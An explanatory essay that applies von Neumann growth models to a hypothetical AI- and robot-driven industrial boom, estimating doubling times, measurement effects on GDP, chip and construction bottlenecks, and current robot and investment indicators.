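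One entry might show how many cents of electricity go into a dollar of aluminum, and another how many cents of aluminum go into a dollar of aircraft. Companion tables show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

In his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replaces human workers with purchases from two new industries. Each existing industry buys $30,000 robot bodies for its physical work and rents computing for all its work, since a robot's AI runs in a data center. A robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of labor a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center. Using Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, Binder calculates that one server could replace more than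 a hundred workers.

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it makes everything it uses, including its workers, and reinvests all its output.

### A steel mill and a machine shop

Suppose an economy has 300 identical machines and only two industries. A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year, using 5 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

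With too many machines in the shops, the economy runs short of steel. With too many in the mills, steel piles up. Growth is fastest when the mills make exactly as much steel as the shops use, which takes 100 machines in the mills and 200 in the shops:

steel made = 100 × 10 tonnes = 1,000 tonnes

steel used = 200 × 5 tonnes = 1,000 tonnes

growth rate = (200 new machines − 30 worn out) / 300 = 57 percent a year

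If new machines keep going to mills and shops in the same proportion, both industries grow at this rate, which is the von Neumann rate. New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds within the year:

doubling time = 0.693 / growth rate = 0.693 / 0.57 = 1.2 years

Growth is slower if each machine needs a robot to operate it. It falls from 57 to 51 percent if the robot takes a tenth as much steel and shop time to build as the machine, and to 23 percent if it takes as much as the machine. If every machine ran twice as many hours without wearing out faster, growth without robots would rise from 57 to 123 percent.

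For 400 industries, the calculation takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output. For each unit of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D gives the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it has to own. To grow at a rate g, the economy has to add g times its existing stock of equipment and buildings each year. The von Neumann rate is the only value of g that allows positive output in every industry.

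### From one year to two or three

Binder calculates growth of 56 percent a year for the United States if factories keep their present hours. Robots could work nights, so he also calculates growth for factories that run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops.

| Years for output to double | Present hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
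| With costlier mining and fuel as well | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| With construction delays as well | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| With consumption as well | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots and data centers have little effect because they make up only about 2 percent of this economy's output. The essay adds that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not matter much. The tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* don't quite support this, because at present hours that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

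Fuel would limit growth more than metal would. As miners turn to poorer ores, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal, but Binder estimates that this lowers the growth rate by only about two percentage points. Oil reserves would be largely exhausted by the time the stock of buildings and machines had quadrupled. If the economy switched completely to nuclear power, or to solar with batteries, output would take about a year and a half to double at projected 2030 costs, even with factories running around the clock.

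Construction delays matter more the faster the economy grows. In a version with one industry,

growth rate = A × e^(−growth rate × delay)

where A is the growth rate without any delay. If A is 80 percent and new capital takes a year to start work, growth is 49 percent. Making the machines twice as productive raises A to 160 percent but growth only to 75 percent. The table assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

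Consumption has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with rivals. In his essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, and so does its consumption.

Other countries' tables give similar results. Across 16 countries, including the United States, the doubling time with free labor averages 1.3 years and ranges from 1.0 in France to 1.8 in Germany. Binder leaves out Ireland because multinational companies shift profits there, which inflates measured output relative to the country's factories.

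All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which suited an economy with expensive workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries drop office buildings, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that need more labor and less machinery. With these changes, output doubles every four to eight months.

### How fast robots could double

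Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gets a similar answer from much less data. In 2022, the value American manufacturers produced was about half the value of their buildings and machines. At that pace, physical capital could double in about two years. This estimate ignores the cost of labor, but Davidson and Hadshar expect night shifts to more than make up for that. AI managers might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

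They also estimate how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives a payback time of under six months for a $100,000 robot, and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster.

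That price applies only if the robot factory already exists. To double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to put up new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would do much of the design and management work now included in a robot's price.

In Binder's model, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double. The payback time is calculated at today's wages, so it shows only that the first robots would be very profitable. Doubling the whole economy also requires new mines, steel mills and power plants, which cost far more than the robots.

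According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. They expect growth to accelerate once robots can build robots, because production gets cheaper with experience. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Based on how quickly fruit flies and rats reproduce, they think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

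### Four years to the first doubling

The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start growing at the maximum rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition to that rate with 71 industries and an imaginary planner who invests wherever it most helps long-run growth, while consumption stays at today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes little of either compared with what the boom requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need expensive plants.

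Binder concludes that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. That means growth of 19 percent a year, then 41 percent, whereas world electricity use grew by 3 percent in 2025. If factories ran around the clock and there were no construction delays, the first doubling would take 2.4 years.

The result depends little on how much people invest at the start, because a sector that doubles every year or so soon makes up for a small initial investment. In a simpler calculation, investors put a share of GDP each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 percent, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1 percent.

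### Why there is no GDP figure

Binder does not convert his result into GDP. He argues that the boom would drastically change the prices any conversion relies on, because machines that make everything, including more machines, would make goods exponentially cheaper. He also thinks physical output is a better guide than GDP to military power, employment and material abundance.

On the steady path, however, prices don't affect real GDP growth, because every industry's output grows at the same rate (57 percent a year in the two-industry example).

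The weights do matter during the transition, when machinery doubles in months and consumption doesn't grow at all. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid each other for machinery, and to fall later. Suppose machinery starts at 5 percent of spending, its output doubles in a year and nothing else changes. Measured growth then depends on what happens to its price:

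| Price of machinery | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 5.0% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Stays the same | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Halves | 5.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

If machinery gets more expensive, growth is higher when measured at the new prices than at the old ones, the opposite of what happened with computers. Official GDP could therefore show faster growth at the start of the boom than a forecast at today's prices would.

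Binder's figures also imply a path for output at fixed prices. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. If consumption stays at that level and the share of output that goes to investment rises,

output compared with today = 0.8 / (1 − share invested)

With factories running around the clock, the share of output invested passes 60 percent by the second year, which implies that output has doubled. The share approaches 90 percent by the fourth year, which implies nearly eight times today's output. Electricity generation in the same scenario only quadruples in 3.8 years. Binder considers utilities the best single proxy for the size of the economy, but early in the boom they would considerably understate its growth.

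### When GDP would show the boom

Real GDP counts new robots and factories as investment, which the model with string quartets leaves out. If machines make up half of spending and their output grows by 70 percent a year (the continuous rate at which it doubles annually), then

contribution to GDP growth = 0.50 × 70% = 35 percentage points

Rapid growth in physical output would be obvious in GDP even if that output were a much smaller share of it. Americans now spend about 13 percent of GDP on structures, equipment and housing. If the output of all these grew by 70 percent a year and their share stayed the same, they would add about 9 percentage points to annual GDP growth.

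The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum to divide past growth among its causes. It attributes almost half of US growth over that period to increases in capital and about a quarter to labor. If machines did all the work, labor's weight would pass to capital, and doubling the capital every year would double output every year.

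These numbers can appear in the official figures only if the price index for machines is accurate. That should be manageable, because Binder's boom doesn't depend on new kinds of machine, and the price of the same robot is much easier to track from year to year than the price of legal advice from an AI.

GDP would also fail to reflect the boom if machines' share of spending collapsed. The usual precedent is farming. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones, who points out that agriculture went from about half of GDP to a couple of percent as food became cheap. Suppose that each year machine output doubles and the price of machines falls by three quarters relative to everything else. Over three years, machines' share of spending falls from 50 percent to 33, 20 and then 11 percent, and their contribution to GDP growth falls from 35 points to 8.

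This is less likely for machines than for food, because people can eat only so much but can use machines to make more machines. A fall in price that steep would also ruin investors. An owner who reinvested everything would have twice as many machines after a year, but each would be worth a quarter as much, so together they would be worth half as much as before. People would keep building machines under those conditions only for some purpose other than profit, such as war.

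Some of the activity might also go unrecorded. Suppose one company owns everything from the mine to the robot factory, employs no workers, buys little from outside, and keeps all the robots it makes. Statisticians would have no sales to record, and if they added up the company's wages and purchases instead, they would find almost nothing. They would have to estimate the robots' value from the price of similar robots, if any were for sale.

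Even with perfect records, GDP growth would pick up late if the automated sector started small. If that sector doubles every year and the rest of the economy doesn't grow, GDP grows by 1.5, 3, 6, 11, 20 and 33 percent in the six years before the two are equal in size. A count of the sector's robots would double every year throughout, so it would show the boom several years before GDP growth became unusual.

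GDP could even fall early in an automation boom, just as the boom becomes able to pay for itself. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, distinguish machines that can reproduce themselves from machines that earn enough to fund their own reproduction. Workers' savings fund some of the early automation, so if automation cuts wages too quickly, it can undermine its own funding. In their model, automation becomes self-financing once machine owners' savings cover the necessary investment. Further automation can help bring this about even if it lowers total output, because it shifts income toward those owners.

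### Dollars, chips and the last task in twenty

Binder's tables are in dollars even though he claims to measure physical output, but this affects the von Neumann rate less than it might seem. In the two-industry example, growth would be 57 percent whether steel cost $200 or $2,000 a tonne, because the price changes neither the tonnes each machine needs nor the tonnes each mill makes. Using dollars does cause errors when one industry combines different products, since the boom may need a different mix of them. This error seems modest, because using 45 industries instead of about 400 lowers the American growth rate with free labor from 61 to 54 percent.

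The age of the tables could matter too. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the American von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947, because industries replaced workers with machinery and now need more capital for each unit of output. If the decline continued after 2017, newer tables would give a somewhat lower rate.

Averages over whole industries may also hide a bottleneck in chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* reports that ASML can make about 65 of these machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and depends on specialized suppliers that have their own limits. This argument concerns AI that can do office work but has no humanoid robots, so it applies mainly to the start of the boom.

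In a reply to readers, Binder (djbinder) said he did not see how chips would be the bottleneck in an economy built for growth, because they are a small part of the capital it needs and it could make up for long lead times by expanding production. He had not investigated the question in detail. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that money, at least, would not be the obstacle. It estimates that Nvidia turned about $6 billion of depreciation on TSMC's factories into $200 billion of revenue in 2025, so the AI industry could afford to pay far more for chip factories than it does.

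Whether chips limit the boom depends on how many it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's rate of about 130 workers per eight-chip server, the 10.7 million H100-equivalents in the United States in 2025 could have replaced about 170 million people, roughly the entire American labor force. Nothing like that happened, so either AI software is not yet good enough or replacing a worker takes more computing than estimated. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain covers four orders of magnitude. If the true figure is a hundred times the central estimate, a server replaces just over one worker, and a shortage of chips could easily hold back the boom.

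Full automation is the most important assumption. Jones and Tonetti find that past productivity growth would have been much lower if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding, even if machines had kept improving. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had done the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. Both claims can be true, since labor would still run short after a little over four doublings. Binder also assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining task, which is plausible for warehouse work but not for, say, repairing an EUV machine.

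Binder's calculation also doesn't estimate the probability of such a boom. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show the boom is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people do.

Higher output also wouldn't necessarily make people better off. In the scenario where output rises almost eightfold in four years, consumption doesn't rise. The fastest-growing economy makes machinery, metals and factories, and could equally make weapons. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

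### Robots, metals and investment today

Anyone who wants to use these quantities as milestones needs to know their present values.

| Indicator | Recent value | In Binder's boom |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use worldwide | 5 million in 2025, up 9% | 20 million robots of all kinds after about four years, in the US alone |
| Humanoid robots ever made | Fewer than 100,000 by May 2025 | Included above |
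| Machinery, share of US output | 1.1% | 17% |
| Primary metals, share of US output | 0.6% | 7% |
| Investment, share of US GDP | 18% | Over 60% by the second year if consumption stays flat |

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number in use rose by about 400,000, or 9 percent, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. At that growth rate, the number in use would double in eight years. There are 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea.

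GDP barely reflects the robot industry yet. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of a year's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Even if that were all American spending, doubling it would add less than 0.06 percentage points to US growth. Robot counts are therefore a much better early indicator, and China is the most important country to watch. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China has about 2 million industrial robots and accounts for 54 percent of new installations. The United States installed just 38,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

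But a count of industrial robots doesn't distinguish an arm that repeats one programmed weld from a machine that can do any job in the factory. Humanoid robots are closer to what Binder has in mind. In a 2025 study that he cites, Epoch AI considered production of 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030, though only if demand surged. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times the total number of humanoid robots made by May 2025.

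Metal and machine tool output would be an early indicator, because the boom would need both before it produced many robots. Mines extract about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year, mostly for steel. In Binder's transition, American metal and machinery output doubles within months, which doesn't happen in an ordinary business cycle. A smaller rise would be ambiguous, because a government can order more steel for reasons unrelated to AI, as Soviet planners did.

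Investment's share of GDP may be the most useful of these figures because it is a ratio of two amounts at current prices and so needs no deflator. Worldwide it has averaged about 25 percent, and much of that investment only replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. The share stays low partly because new factories are useless without workers to staff them. If robots removed that limit, investment should rise to a much larger share of GDP before most of the new factories produced anything. The AI boom has not yet had this effect in the United States, where spending on computing and data centers has risen while other private investment has fallen.
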